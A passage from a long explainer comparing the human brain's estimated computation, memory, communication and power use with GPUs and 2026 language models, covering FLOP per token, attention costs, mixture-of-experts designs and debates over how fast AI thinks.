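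To get this figure, Byrnes guesses that at least 10% of the cortex mainly stores information that a 2022 language model also stored, such as grammar, vocabulary and general knowledge. He also guesses that engineers could compress GPT-3, OpenAI's 175-billion-parameter language model from 2020, to 100 gigabytes with little loss, and that it would still hold a hundred times as much of this kind of information as any person. On these guesses, a person would need about one gigabyte for this information, and the whole cortex would need about ten.

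As a check, he notes that a person who permanently stored 100 bits every second for 25 years would accumulate 10 gigabytes, and that rate seems to him too high, if anything. He also doubts that sight, speech and movement add much, because existing programs do each at least decently and he believes each program would compress to less than a gigabyte.

If Byrnes is right, the brain's knowledge would fill an eighth of one H100's memory rather than the memory of 1,250 H100s. The RTX 4090, a gaming GPU with a bandwidth of about 10^12 bytes a second, could read all of that knowledge 100 times a second. Byrnes uses this as part of his case that such a GPU could run human-level AI.

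Byrnes suggests that the brain uses a thousand synapses to store one bit because synapses also calculate. A bit that the brain uses in 1,000 different calculations may therefore need 1,000 synapses, whereas a computer can store it once and fetch it each time. For example, he thinks that hundreds of thousands of small regions in the visual cortex each have to learn to detect edges in their own part of the visual field, while an image classifier can use the same parameters everywhere. But the visual cortex is only 18% of the neocortex, and he has no equally clear explanation for the rest.

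Critics replied that Byrnes had assumed much of what he needed to show. His estimate holds only if a 2022 language model already stored everything that human language ability requires, which nobody had established.

Cannell also objected that compressing the brain's knowledge into 10 gigabytes could raise the FLOP/s required. A compact network uses all its parameters at every step, while a larger one can look up only the part it needs, and the brain may use extra synapses to save computation in this way. Byrnes answered that, if so, the brain should use much less computation than GPT-3 for a similar piece of thinking, but by his rough count it uses ten times more. Cannell's count had them about equal. Both counts treat one step of GPT-3 as similar to 0.3 seconds of activity in a tenth of the cortex, which is little more than a guess.

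### Sparse brains and dense chips

Cannell also objects that brain activity is sparse, while GPUs reach their advertised speeds only on dense arithmetic. Neurons in the cortex connect to only some of the cells around them. He estimates that a dense version of the network would need at least 10^15 weights, most of them zero, and that running it 100 times a second would take about 10^17 FLOP/s, compared with the 10^14 Byrnes had assumed.

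Skipping the zeros would save arithmetic, but the program would still have to fetch about one byte from memory for every operation. At 10^14 operations a second, that would take the bandwidth of 100 RTX 4090s.

Byrnes replies that nobody has to reproduce neurons one by one. A programmer who understood what a group of 100 neurons does might be able to write it as a single function. He compares a neuron-by-neuron simulation to multiplying two numbers on a laptop by simulating every transistor in a pocket calculator, which would be orders of magnitude slower than multiplying them directly. The argument is sound for a calculator because engineers understand how it works, but neuroscientists don't yet understand the cortex well enough to say how large the saving would be. Byrnes guesses a factor of 100 and says he offers no justification for it.

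Cannell estimates the hardware for a network wired like a brain, while Byrnes estimates the hardware for any program that can do the brain's job. Carlsmith's range also covers any such program, but he derives it by modelling the brain synapse by synapse. Combining 10^15 FLOP/s from that model with Byrnes's 10 gigabytes therefore mixes figures for two different machines. A program that needed only 10 gigabytes would probably not do its arithmetic synapse by synapse, so it could need far fewer FLOP/s than Carlsmith's figure, or more if Cannell is right about compression.

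### Byrnes's corrections

In June 2024, Byrnes withdrew his claim that people store at most 10 gigabytes, after a reader reminded him of Kim Peek, a savant who supposedly memorised at least 9,000 books almost word for word. Byrnes estimates that storing them would take about 3 gigabytes as compressed text, and possibly much more, so he raised his limit to about 100 gigabytes, or 10^12 bits.

He also acknowledged that he had been careless about the difference between how much information a brain has stored and how much it can store. A brain that is still learning may have to keep track of a vast number of possible beliefs, nearly all of them false, in case evidence for one builds up. Large networks might need their spare capacity for the same reason, even though engineers can compress them after training. Byrnes expects human-level AI to keep learning while it runs, so this gives some support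 to the critics who thought capacity mattered.

Neither correction changed his conclusion about gaming GPUs. He thinks the spare capacity matters for less than 1% of spikes through synapses, and that AI researchers could work around a memory shortage. But 100 gigabytes is more than an H100 holds and about four times what an RTX 4090 holds. He also says that one of the most plausible ways he could be wrong is that AI will need 10 to 100 terabytes.

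A popular estimate of the brain's storage is higher still, at 2.5 petabytes (2.5×10^15 bytes). One commenter on the bandwidth post traced it to Reber (2010). Another found it implausible because that much storage could hold a one-megabyte picture for every second of a long life. A third replied that seeing and walking may depend on a lot of stored information that people can't notice by introspection.

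The memory estimates run from 10 gigabytes to 2.5 petabytes, a factor of 250,000. Carlsmith's range for FLOP/s spans a factor of 10,000, so the memory needed to match a brain is even less certain than the computing power.

### Estimates from communication

Researchers have also compared how much information brains and computers move internally. AI Impacts' *Brain performance in TEPS* uses traversed edges per second (TEPS), a measure from a supercomputer benchmark. The computer searches a large random network, and its score is the number of links it follows each second.

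AI Impacts estimates a brain's traversed edges per second (TEPS) by counting the spikes that pass through synapses. It multiplies 1.8×10^14 to 3.2×10^14 synapses by 0.1 to 2 spikes a second, which gives about 2×10^13 to 6×10^14 TEPS. The best supercomputer score in November 2014 was 2.3×10^13 TEPS, near the bottom of that range.

AI Impacts converted the result to FLOP/s using the scores of eight supercomputers, which had 500 to 600 FLOP/s for each TEPS. If the brain had the same ratio, it would perform about 10^16 to 3×10^17 FLOP/s. AI Impacts did not investigate whether the brain has this ratio.

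The conversion and Carlsmith's estimate both start from the number of spikes through synapses, so the conversion is not independent evidence for the top of Carlsmith's range. They differ mainly in the multiplier. Carlsmith allows 1 to 100 FLOP for each spike, based on what a synapse does, while AI Impacts' multiplier of 500 to 600 comes from the design of supercomputers. A supercomputer with more arithmetic units than the benchmark could use would raise that multiplier for reasons unrelated to brains.

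Paul Christiano, who advised on Carlsmith's project, made a looser comparison between communication in the brain and in a V100. It suggests that the brain's computing power is 10^14 FLOP/s or less, assuming that a brain that communicates no more than the chip also computes no more. Carlsmith included communication estimates mainly to prompt further work and did not vet them.

The two estimates disagree mostly because they compare the brain with different machines. In the TEPS benchmark, a supercomputer has to send messages along unpredictable routes, often between separate processors. This is slow, so matching the brain's traffic seems to take a very large machine. A V100 moves data over short distances and in regular blocks, so it can move far more data for the same amount of arithmetic, and the brain's traffic looks modest by comparison.

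The estimate also depends on what counts as a message. AI Impacts counts a spike once for every synapse it reaches, but a computer could send each spike once and look up its destinations on arrival. The brain's 10^11 neurons would then send 10^10 to 10^11 messages a second. If each message used five bytes to identify the neuron that sent it, the total would be at most 5×10^11 bytes a second, about a seventh of one H100's memory bandwidth.

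AI Impacts expects traffic in a real brain to be somewhat easier to handle than traffic in the benchmark's random network if more of the brain's connections are local. But each node in the brain has 3,600 to 6,400 links, compared with 32 in the benchmark, and the count excludes signals inside neurons.

### Power

A brain runs on about 20 watts. An H100 can draw 700 watts, as much as 35 brains, and the data centre uses more power for cooling, networking and other equipment.

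Whether the brain or an H100 computes more per watt depends on the brain estimate. At its dense 16-bit peak, an H100 delivers about 1.4×10^12 FLOP/s per watt. If the brain's work takes 10^13 FLOP/s, the brain delivers the equivalent of 5×10^11 FLOP/s per watt, and the H100 is nearly three times as efficient. At 10^15 FLOP/s, the brain is 35 times as efficient as the H100, and at 10^17 it is 3,500 times as efficient.

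Memory can make the gap much larger. The 1,250 H100s needed to store a brain-sized network could draw 875 kilowatts, as much as about 44,000 brains. Running 1,000 copies that share the weights would reduce this to about 1,600 watts per copy, including the chips that hold each copy's own record. Cannell estimates about a kilowatt per copy, which is 100 times what a brain uses but only ten times what a whole human body uses. He attributes much of the brain's advantage to distance, because a GPU uses energy to move each weight from memory to the arithmetic units, while a brain keeps the weight in the synapse and sends only the spike.

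Byrnes doubts that energy use matters much in practice. A machine that used a thousand times as much power as a brain would draw 20 kilowatts, which costs about $2 an hour at 10 cents per kilowatt-hour.

A language model that produces text at the speed of human speech uses much less than a whole GPU. In the example with 1.6 trillion parameters, 20 H100s draw up to 14 kilowatts. With a batch of 100 users, they could generate about 37 tokens a second for each user, at 140 watts per user. People speak at about 150 words a minute, or a little over three tokens a second. If other users used the spare capacity, one stream of text at that speed would account for about 13 watts. Larger batches would lower this figure, and the overheads that the example leaves out would raise it.

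Thirteen watts is less than a brain uses, but the brain also sees, hears and controls a body. A model that writes thousands of tokens of reasoning before it answers must run much faster than speech to reply as quickly as a person, and its power use rises in proportion.

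## How much computation does a language model spend on each token?

A language model does roughly two floating-point operations (FLOP) per token for every parameter it uses. GPT-3 uses all of its 175 billion parameters, so each token takes about 3.5×10^11 FLOP. Many developers publish their models' sizes, so a model's computation is much better known than the brain's. The two-FLOP rule leaves out attention, the step that relates each token to the earlier ones. In a long text, attention can take more computation than everything else combined.

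### Two operations per parameter

A language model represents each token as a list of several thousand numbers. The model's layers multiply this list by matrices whose entries are the parameters. To compute each number in the result, the chip multiplies each number in the list by a parameter and adds the product to a running total. Each parameter therefore takes part in one multiplication and one addition per token. For example, a matrix with 8,192 rows and 8,192 columns holds about 67 million parameters and takes about 134 million FLOP per token.

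*How fast can an LLM go?*, a blog post that calculates the theoretical top speed of language models, explains why the rule can ignore most other steps. Rescaling a list of numbers, for instance, takes far less work than a matrix multiplication because the work grows only in proportion to the list's length. The post also leaves out the embedding parameters, which give each possible token its starting list of numbers, because the model looks them up instead of multiplying by them.

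### Active parameters

GPT-3 is a dense model, meaning it uses all its parameters to process each token. Most of the largest open-weight models (those whose parameters anyone can download) are now mixture-of-experts models. Their layers contain many small networks, called experts, and the model selects a few of them for each token.

Kimi K3, which the Chinese company Moonshot AI released in July 2026, is one of these. According to Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3*, the model selects 16 of its 896 experts for each token, and two more experts process every token. Only 104 billion of its 2.8 trillion parameters, or 3.7%, are active for each token. A token therefore takes about 2.1×10^11 FLOP, compared with 5.6×10^12 if the model used all its parameters. K3 has 16 times as many parameters as GPT-3 but does only about 60% as much arithmetic per token.

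The two-FLOP rule also holds within an expert. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), a report by the Chinese company DeepSeek on its own models, counts 6hd operations for passing one token through one expert. Each expert has three h-by-d matrices, or 3hd parameters in total, so this is two operations per parameter.

Leaving parameters inactive saves arithmetic but not memory, because the next token may use different experts. K3 stores most of its parameters in 4 bits each, so they take up about 1.4×10^12 bytes, which requires the memory of 18 H100s.

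The number format also affects which chip rating to use. K3 multiplies 4-bit parameters by 8-bit numbers. DeepSeek notes that existing chips do this no faster than they multiply two 8-bit numbers, so the 8-bit rating is the right one. At its dense 8-bit peak, an H100 could do the arithmetic for about 9,500 K3 tokens a second, if memory supplied the data fast enough.

### Attention

For every token, each layer computes and stores two lists of numbers, a key and a value. To process a new token, the layer compares it with the key of every earlier token to get a relevance score, and then adds up the earlier tokens' values in proportion to their scores. If each list has D numbers, scoring one earlier token takes D multiplications and D additions, and including its value takes D more of each. Attention therefore takes 4D FLOP for every earlier token in every layer. None of these operations involves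 a parameter, so they come on top of the two-FLOP rule:

FLOP per token ≈ 2 × active parameters + 4 × layers × D × earlier tokens

*How fast can an LLM go?* uses a model built like Meta's Llama 3, with 69.3 billion parameters and 80 layers, which represents each token as a list of 8,192 numbers. Calculations with the parameters take 1.4×10^11 FLOP per token, however long the text is. Attention adds 2.6 million FLOP for each earlier token.

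| Earlier tokens | FLOP for parameters | FLOP for attention | Attention relative to parameters |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 1.4×10^11 | 2.6×10^9 | 2% |
| 10,000 | 1.4×10^11 | 2.6×10^10 | 19% |
| 53,000 | 1.4×10^11 | 1.4×10^11 | 100% |
| 100,000 | 1.4×10^11 | 2.6×10^11 | 190% |
| 1,000,000 | 1.4×10^11 | 2.6×10^12 | 1,900% |

Attention adds a negligible amount of computation in a short conversation, about a fifth at 10,000 tokens (some 7,500 words), and as much as the parameters require at about 53,000 tokens. Over a whole prompt, attention and the parameters require equal computation at about 106,000 tokens, because the average token has only half the prompt before it. Beyond that length, doubling the prompt more than triples the total computation.

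The last row is hypothetical, and developers who offer million-token contexts have found ways to avoid that much computation. In some layers, DeepSeek-V4 merges the keys and values of every few tokens into one entry and compares each new token in full with only the most relevant entries. In other layers, it merges many more tokens into each entry and uses all the entries. With a million tokens of context, the larger V4 model needs 27% as many FLOP per token as its predecessor, V3.2, which already restricted attention. DeepSeek measures this in equivalent 8-bit operations, so part of the reduction may come from using lower-precision numbers.

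Kimi K3 uses linear attention in 69 of its 93 layers. Linear attention keeps a fixed-size summary of the earlier text instead of a growing list of keys and values, so only the other 24 layers need more computation per token as the text gets longer.

The developers of closed models don't describe their models' attention in this detail, but response times offer some evidence. *Leading AI companies*, from the research institute Epoch AI, lists Jason Li's measurements of four 2026 models. The delay before the first token of an answer grows with the square of the prompt's length for two versions of OpenAI's GPT-5.6, and almost in proportion to the length for Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 5 and Claude Opus 5. Ordinary attention would produce the first pattern on long prompts. The second suggests that Anthropic uses a kind of attention that needs less computation, though response times also depend on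 the hardware and on how a company divides the work among its chips.

### Reading and writing

A token takes about as many FLOP to read as to write, but reading is faster. All the tokens of a prompt are available from the start, so the chip can process them together, as it does with tokens from a batch of users. Processing about 295 tokens for each parameter fetched from memory is enough to keep an H100's arithmetic units busy with 8-bit numbers. Arithmetic speed limits how fast the chip reads longer prompts, while memory bandwidth usually limits writing, even with many users in a batch.

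*How fast can an LLM go?* works through both cases for the 69.3-billion-parameter model on two H100s. Reading a prompt of 1,024 tokens takes 1.45×10^14 FLOP and therefore at least 37 milliseconds. To write one token for each of 64 users, the chips must fetch 69 gigabytes of parameters and 16 gigabytes of stored keys and values, which takes 12.8 milliseconds. The arithmetic for those 64 tokens takes only 2.3 milliseconds, so the arithmetic units are idle more than 80% of the time. Each written token takes about 0.2 milliseconds of the machine's time, five to six times as much as a token it reads. In the benchmarks the post cites, most real systems reached 20% to 50% of these calculated speeds.

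Mixture-of-experts models need larger batches. Storing parameters in 4 bits halves the number of tokens needed per fetched parameter, to about 150. But each token goes to only 1/56 of K3's selectable experts, so a batch needs more than 8,000 tokens for the average expert to receive 150.

Developers can use some of the idle arithmetic capacity through speculative decoding. A small, fast model predicts the next few tokens, and the large model checks them all at once, much as it processes a prompt. This speeds up generation but raises the FLOP per finished token, because the large model also processes predictions that turn out to be wrong.

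Prices reflect some of the difference. Mistral AI lists output from *Mistral Large 4* at three times the price of input, and input that its servers have already processed and stored at a tenth of the normal input price.

### From GPT-3 to the models of 2026

The table below uses the two-FLOP rule and leaves out attention, so its figures are too low for long texts. "Published" means the parameter count is public, but the FLOP figure is still calculated.

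*The Reaction of Financial Markets to the Releases of DeepSeek R1* (2026) gives the size of the open-weight model DeepSeek R1. The sizes of the other open-weight models come from *Kimi K2* (2025) for Kimi K2, *A.X K2 Technical Report* (2026) for A.X K2, and Mistral AI's *Introducing Mistral 3* (2025) for Mistral Large 3. For Mistral Large 4, news.at's *Mistral Large 4* reports the size given in the model's documentation.

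| Model | Year | Total parameters | Active parameters | FLOP per token | Status |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 | 2020 | 175 billion | 175 billion | 3.5×10^11 | Published |
| GPT-4 | 2023 | 1.8 trillion | 280 billion | 5.6×10^11 | Rumoured |
| DeepSeek R1 | 2025 | 671 billion | 37 billion | 7.4×10^10 | Published |
| Kimi K2 | 2025 | 1 trillion | 32 billion | 6.4×10^10 | Published |
| GPT-5 | 2025 | Unknown | 50–300 billion | 1–6×10^11 | Estimated |
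| Mistral Large 3 | 2025 | 675 billion | 41 billion | 8.2×10^10 | Published |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 2026 | 284 billion | 13 billion | 2.6×10^10 | Published |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 2026 | 1.6 trillion | 49 billion | 9.8×10^10 | Published |
| Kimi K3 | 2026 | 2.8 trillion | 104 billion | 2.1×10^11 | Published |
| A.X K2 | 2026 | 688 billion | 33 billion | 6.6×10^10 | Published |
| Mistral Large 4 | 2026 | 1 trillion | 52 billion | 1.0×10^11 | Published |

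OpenAI has never confirmed the figures for GPT-4. Epoch AI estimated the range for GPT-5 and used it to work out how many tokens OpenAI's chips could produce.

Researchers have published estimates of the total size of the closed frontier models of 2026, but apparently no careful estimates of their active parameters. *Inferring the Size of Large Language Models From Popular Text Memorization* (2026) derives a lower bound on a model's size from how much well-known text it has memorised. The bound is 433 billion parameters for Claude Opus 4.6 and 217 billion for GPT-5.3.

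*Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (2026) instead estimates a model's size from its score on questions about obscure facts. It fits a curve to the scores and sizes of 93 open-weight models, then uses the curve to find the size that matches a closed model's score. This gives Opus 4.6 about 1.6 trillion parameters, with a 90% range from 503 billion to 5.1 trillion. An earlier version of the analysis gave 5.3 trillion, just outside that range. The method gives the later Opus 4.8 only 236 billion, which the paper attributes to it refusing to answer more often, not to it being smaller.

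Neither method gives FLOP per token, because we don't know what share of a closed model's parameters is active for each token. In the open-weight models in the table, the share is between 3% and 6%. If Opus 4.6 had 1.6 trillion parameters and a similar active share, each token would take 1 to 2×10^11 FLOP. But one informal guess is that Opus 4.8 has about 650 billion active parameters and the larger Claude Mythos 5 about 1.3 trillion, which would mean 1.3×10^12 and 2.6×10^12 FLOP per token. The person who made the guess calculated that Anthropic would have gross margins of 83% to 89% on models of those sizes at its current prices, but Anthropic has not confirmed the sizes.

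Based on the published figures, FLOP per token has not grown since 2020. Every open-weight model in the table uses fewer FLOP per token than GPT-3, and Epoch AI's range for GPT-5 is about 0.3 to 1.7 times GPT-3's figure. Even the guess for Mythos 5, six years after GPT-3, is only about seven times GPT-3's figure.

Computation per token could still start to rise. Moonshot AI's Kimi K3 has more than three times as many active parameters as Kimi K2, released a year earlier, and Mistral AI's Large 4 has about a quarter more than Large 3.

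### More tokens for each task

GPT-3 could handle at most 2,048 tokens at a time, counting both the prompt and the answer. At 3.5×10^11 FLOP per token, it could use at most about 7×10^14 FLOP on one request. Kimi K3 and the DeepSeek-V4 models accept about a million tokens, 500 times as many.

Models now use many more tokens for two main reasons. Reasoning models write out intermediate steps, often at great length, before they answer. Agents, which are models that carry out a task by running programs, searching the web or editing files, take many such actions and read the result of each.

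Epoch AI reports that GPT-5 typically used 100,000 to 1 million tokens on software tasks that take a person about an hour. The tasks came from METR, an organisation that tests the abilities of AI systems. With Epoch AI's range of FLOP per token, one such task takes 10^16 to 6×10^17 FLOP, or 14 to 840 times the most that GPT-3 could spend on a request. (GPT-3 could not have done the task at all, so this is growth in what people use a model for, and not in the cost of the same work.)

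A smaller model can also partly make up for having fewer parameters by generating more tokens. DeepSeek reports that V4-Flash does about as well as V4-Pro on reasoning tasks when it reasons for longer, though it still does worse on tests of knowledge and the hardest agent tasks. Flash has about a quarter as many active parameters, so it can generate nearly four times as many tokens as Pro before it uses more computation, not counting the computation for attention.

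In agent work, the computation per token also rises as the task goes on. Kimi K3's instructions require developers to send the model's earlier reasoning back to it at every turn, so its context keeps growing. In a web-browsing test, Moonshot AI shortened the history only after it reached 300,000 tokens. At that length, the Llama-style model in the attention example would use nearly six times as much computation on attention as on its parameters. Storing the keys and values avoids reprocessing the old text, but each new token still has to attend to it.

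The trend does not hold for every new model. Artificial Analysis (2026), a company that benchmarks AI models, found that GPT-5.5 used about 40% fewer output tokens than its predecessor on the company's tests, although the tests cost about 20% more to run.

There seems to be no public data series that tracks tokens per task over several years using the same tasks and counting method. Comparing GPT-3 with current agents gives strong evidence of growth, but little evidence of how fast it happened from year to year. Data on total use are more plentiful but harder to interpret. For example, in September 2026, Yafah Edelman and Luke Emberson of Epoch AI reported that OpenAI researchers' use of coding agents, valued at customer prices, had recently been doubling about every month. That could reflect longer tasks, more tasks, or a switch to more expensive models.

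## Does a running language model use more or less computation than a brain?

Epoch AI estimates that GPT-5 uses 1 to 6×10^11 FLOP per token, a range that also roughly fits the largest open-weight models of 2026. Brain estimates are per second, so comparing the two requires deciding how many tokens count as a second of a brain's work. This could be the number a model writes in a second or the number a person would think in a second. Comparing the total computation for a whole task avoids this decision.

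The table shows the brain's computation divided by the model's. A figure above 1 means that the model uses less.

| Unit of work | Model's computation (FLOP) | Brain at 10^13 | Brain at 10^15 | Brain at 10^17 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One second at 50–100 tokens a second | 5×10^12 to 6×10^13 | 0.2–2 | 17–200 | 1,700–20,000 |
| One second at human thinking speed | 8×10^11 to 5×10^12 | 2–12 | 200–1,200 | 20,000–120,000 |
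| One software task that takes a person an hour | 10^16 to 6×10^17 | 0.06–3.6 | 6–360 | 600–36,000 |

If the brain's work takes 10^15 FLOP/s or more, the model uses less computation than the brain in every row. At 10^13 FLOP/s, the model may use more or less.

### Seconds, thoughts and tasks

Generating text for one user at 50 to 100 tokens a second uses an amount of computation near the bottom of the mechanistic range. But the speed depends on how the company runs its servers as well as on the model. A commenter on *What will GPT 2030 look like*, a forecast from 2023, reports that one version of GPT-4 wrote about 3,000 tokens a minute shortly after its release and about 1,200 later. Its computation per second fell by 60%, but this is no reason to think the model had become less like a brain.

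The second row assumes the model runs at human thinking speed. *What will GPT 2030 look like* puts this speed at 380 words a minute, based on a 2016 study by Korba. At four tokens for every three words, that is about 500 tokens a minute, or eight a second.

Korba's figure is for thought as it occurs, in flashes of a few words. When he expanded the flashes into full sentences, the rate rose to about 4,200 words a minute. The forecast chose 380 words a minute because it is close to the speeds at which people read (300) and listen (about 400). If the expanded rate is the right one, a model needs 93 tokens a second to keep up, and the middle brain estimate is 18 to 110 times the model's computation, a ratio eleven times lower than at 380 words a minute.

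The third row uses Epoch AI's figure of 100,000 to 1 million tokens for GPT-5 on METR's hour-long software tasks. In an hour, the brain uses 3.6×10^18 FLOP at the middle estimate and 3.6×10^16 at the low one. A person thinking at 500 tokens a minute uses 30,000 tokens in an hour, so GPT-5 uses 3 to 33 times as many for the same task. This is why the gap is smaller for a task than for a second of thought.

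The task figure may be too low. Epoch AI prices all of GPT-5's tokens at the output rate, but an agent also processes input, which takes about as many FLOP per token. *Tokenomics* (Salim, 2026) measured GPT-5's token use in 30 software tasks done through ChatDev, a system in which several agents work together, and found that 53.9% of the tokens were input on average. If Epoch AI's count covers only output, adding input in the same proportion multiplies the computation by about 2.2. The task then takes 2×10^16 to 1.3×10^18 FLOP, and a brain running at 10^15 FLOP/s uses 3 to 170 times as much in an hour.

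Other agents may read far more than this. According to *FlowPlan* (2026), a coding agent sends the whole conversation so far to the model at every step, so its token use grows with both the number of steps and the length of the conversation. If an agent takes 50 steps and each adds 2,000 tokens, the conversation ends at 100,000 tokens, but the agent has sent about 2.6 million. *FlowPlan* counts all of these as processed, even when the provider charges less for text it has stored. That count overstates the FLOP when the server has kept the keys and values from earlier steps, because it then does not repeat most of the arithmetic. For the smallest model in the range, the same work could appear as 10^16 FLOP or as 2.6×10^17, depending on whether one counts each token once or every time it is sent.

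None of these figures includes attention, which can take more computation than the rest of the model late in a long task. They also leave out the largest closed models. One informal guess is that Claude Mythos 5 uses 2.6×10^12 FLOP per token. At human thinking speed, it would then need about 2×10^13 FLOP/s, which is twice the low brain estimate and a fiftieth of the middle one.

### Speed or throughput?

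Ege Erdil's *Processor clock speeds are not how fast AIs think* (January 2024) argues against the claim that AI thinks millions of times faster than humans. Some people have concluded this because neurons fire 1 to 100 times a second, while a GPU's clock ticks about a billion times a second.

Erdil first argues that a chip can do almost nothing useful in one tick. An A100 needs about 30 ticks to fetch a number from its nearest cache (a small, fast memory) and 200 to 350 from the next. A matrix multiplication that uses the chip efficiently takes about 100 microseconds. A typical large model has around 100 layers with at least two multiplications in each, and each multiplication has to wait for the one before it. That makes 20 milliseconds per token, or 50 tokens a second, which Erdil considers not too far from human reading speed. Batching does not make any one user's text appear sooner.

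Erdil also calculates that a brain with 10^15 FLOP/s of computing power could run models that use 10^11 to 10^12 FLOP per token at 1,000 to 10,000 tokens a second. He concludes that in 2024 language models did not think faster than people in any meaningful sense. He thinks discussions of cognitive ability should use FLOP per token, FLOP/s and the amount of computation used in training.

This conclusion depends on the brain estimate. At 10^13 FLOP/s, the same division gives 10 to 100 tokens a second, which is about how fast companies serve these models. The conclusion also assumes that a brain could use its FLOP/s to run another program, though Carlsmith's figure is only what a computer would need to replace a brain. A commenter on the clock-speed post made a similar objection, and added that a process using less computation might produce the brain's outputs, perhaps just by skipping steps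 that don't affect the result. Erdil answered that a future GPT-4 might also run on a tenth of the computation, and that the amount it needs today still matters.

The same commenter pointed out that 50 tokens a second is about five lines of code a second, or 18,000 lines an hour, at least 100 times what a programmer writes. Erdil replied that quality matters too, because a program can produce random tokens very quickly, and GPT-4 was slower per token than GPT-3.5 but better at difficult problems. Measurements in *What will GPT 2030 look like* support him on the trade-off between speed and quality. In the Pythia family of open models, the version with 70 million parameters generated about 32,000 tokens a minute on an A100, while the version with 12 billion generated 1,800.

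Another commenter proposed comparing speeds only on tasks that both people and machines can do, especially the hardest ones. He thought the language models of early 2024 were already 10 to 100 times as fast as people by that standard. Erdil objected that a calculator would then think faster than GPT-4, and the commenter agreed that it does at arithmetic. But a machine that can do a task may still be slow at it. Erdil's example is chess in 1997, when a program on an ordinary computer needed orders of magnitude more time than the best players to match them.

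Developers can also raise the 50-token limit, at least up to a point, by accepting less total output from their hardware. The forecast describes a way to spread each multiplication over many chips, which makes a model k² times as fast but reduces the hardware's total output by a factor of k. With k = 5, chips that could run 125 copies of a model would instead run one copy 25 times as fast, and do a fifth as much work overall. *LLMs can be faster* adds that nothing in physics limits a human-level AI to human speed, and cites chips designed for very fast replies as an early sign of what is possible.

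Which measure matters more depends on whether the work can be divided. Ten thousand copies of a model can check ten thousand documents at once, but adding copies doesn't speed up a long chain of reasoning. One commenter on the clock-speed post therefore argued that only the speed of sequential thought accelerates history, because a researcher who thinks 10 to 100 times as fast gets through decades of thought in a year. Another replied that experiments would soon hold such a researcher back. For example, designing an engine might take ten rounds of manufacturing and testing at two months each, so a project that takes people a century would still take 20 months.

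Erdil is right that clock speeds are almost useless for judging how fast a model thinks. His case for throughput is weaker, because throughput can show which of two chips does more arithmetic but doesn't measure how much thought a brain gets from each operation.

### Why might a model need so much less?

At human thinking speed, the middle brain estimate is 200 to 1,200 times the model's computation. The simplest explanation is that the estimate is too high. Byrnes, in *Thoughts on hardware / compute requirements for AGI*, calls 10^14 FLOP/s a very conservative upper bound on what human-level AI would need, which would reduce the gap to 20 to 120 times. Carlsmith's comparison with image classifiers gives some support to a lower estimate, since it would give 10^13 to 10^14 FLOP/s without his hundredfold allowance for human-level vision. But classifiers only label pictures, and a language model's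 success at writing shows how much computation is needed for writing, not for everything else a brain does. Writing may be a small part of that work.

A brain also sees, hears, moves a body and learns at the same time. *The scale of the brain vs machine learning* (2022), a blog post, assigns about 6% of the cortex to the two areas best known for language, about 30% to vision and 7% to hearing. If computation is proportional to each area's share of the cortex, comparing a language model with the language areas alone reduces the gap by a factor of about 17. That factor is probably too large, because according to the post, abstract logic and long-term consistency likely depend on other regions, and someone debugging a program needs both.

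A language model that learned from every token it processed would use about three times as much computation as one that processed the same tokens without learning. In standard training, calculating how to adjust the parameters takes about twice as much computation as running the network, and the model would have to do both.

Models also still fail at things that people do, so they may use less computation than a brain because they do less. *35 Thoughts About AGI and 1 About GPT-5*, written around the time of GPT-5's release, suggests that models lacked memory, continuous learning and possibly judgement, though its author admits to not knowing what the missing part is. The history of the models provides a partial test of whether too little computation per token is the main obstacle. If it were, large gains in ability should have required more computation per token, but GPT-5 completes software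 tasks that were far beyond GPT-3 with roughly as many FLOP per token. Whatever today's models still can't do may also require more tokens, which would increase the computation per task but not per token.

Finally, a token may be worth less than a unit of human thought. The most direct evidence is GPT-5's use of 3 to 33 times as many tokens as a person would think in an hour, though this applies only to software. *What will GPT 2030 look like* notes that language models are wordy and that people think in fragments. But it adds that models are writing as well as thinking, and that some of what they write, such as code or an argument with references, would take a person much longer to produce. Epoch AI gives translation as a case where GPT-5 needs far fewer tokens than a person's thinking time would suggest. Much of what a brain does while solving a problem, such as recognising what is on the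 screen, probably never becomes words.

Multiplying the factors for language areas (17), learning (3) and tokens per task (3 to 33) gives about 170 to 1,700, enough to explain the whole gap without lowering the brain estimate. The factors are rough and they overlap, since some of the extra tokens may make up for skills that models lack. Still, a gap of this size is poor evidence that 10^15 FLOP/s is too high. It is also poor evidence that 10^15 is right, because a brain estimate of 10^13 leaves a gap of a factor of only 2 to 12, which any one of the factors could explain.

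### Parameters and synapses

Another comparison is between a model's number of parameters and the brain's number of synapses, which doesn't require estimating how many FLOP a spike is equivalent to.

*GPT 175bee* treats a parameter and a synapse as roughly equal in storage, since engineers can compress a parameter to eight or even four bits and a synapse holds about five. But synapses, unlike parameters, change on both fast and slow timescales.

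*The scale of the brain vs machine learning* multiplies the cortex's 16 billion neurons by 1,000 synapses each to get 16 trillion "parameters". The cerebellum, a structure at the back of the brain that helps control movement, has far more neurons (70 billion), but nearly all are small cells with about five synapses each, so the post gives it only 0.5 to 1 trillion parameters. The post's total for the whole brain is 10 to 30 trillion. This is well below Carlsmith's 100 trillion to 1,000 trillion synapses because the post uses the low figure for synapses per neuron and does not apply it to the cerebellum.

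Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion parameters. The brain has 4 to 11 times as many by the post's count and 36 to 360 times as many by Carlsmith's. Counting only the parameters K3 uses on any one token makes these ratios about 27 times higher.

The post estimates that the brain's language areas hold 400 to 700 million neurons and therefore 400 to 700 billion parameters, about the size of the largest language models of 2022, such as Google's PaLM with 540 billion. The post's own figures imply a somewhat higher estimate, since six per cent of 16 billion neurons is nearly a billion. The post infers that a parameter is about as useful in a model as in a brain, and that the models of the time were near human level at language itself, to within an order of magnitude.

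Its figures for the senses do not fit that rule. By the same count, the visual cortex has 3 to 5 trillion parameters, yet the best image classifiers had about 100 million and the image generator Stable Diffusion about 900 million. The auditory cortex has 700 billion to 1 trillion, while OpenAI's Whisper, with 1.2 billion, transcribed speech with close to human accuracy. The brain may need more parameters because it solves a much harder problem, such as understanding continuous video. Image models may also need fewer because they reuse parameters across an image, a technique called weight sharing that Byrnes also describes. But a commenter on *The surprising parameter efficiency of vision models* says that this reduction shrinks quickly at the more abstract stages of vision, so weight sharing alone may not explain a gap of three to four orders of magnitude.

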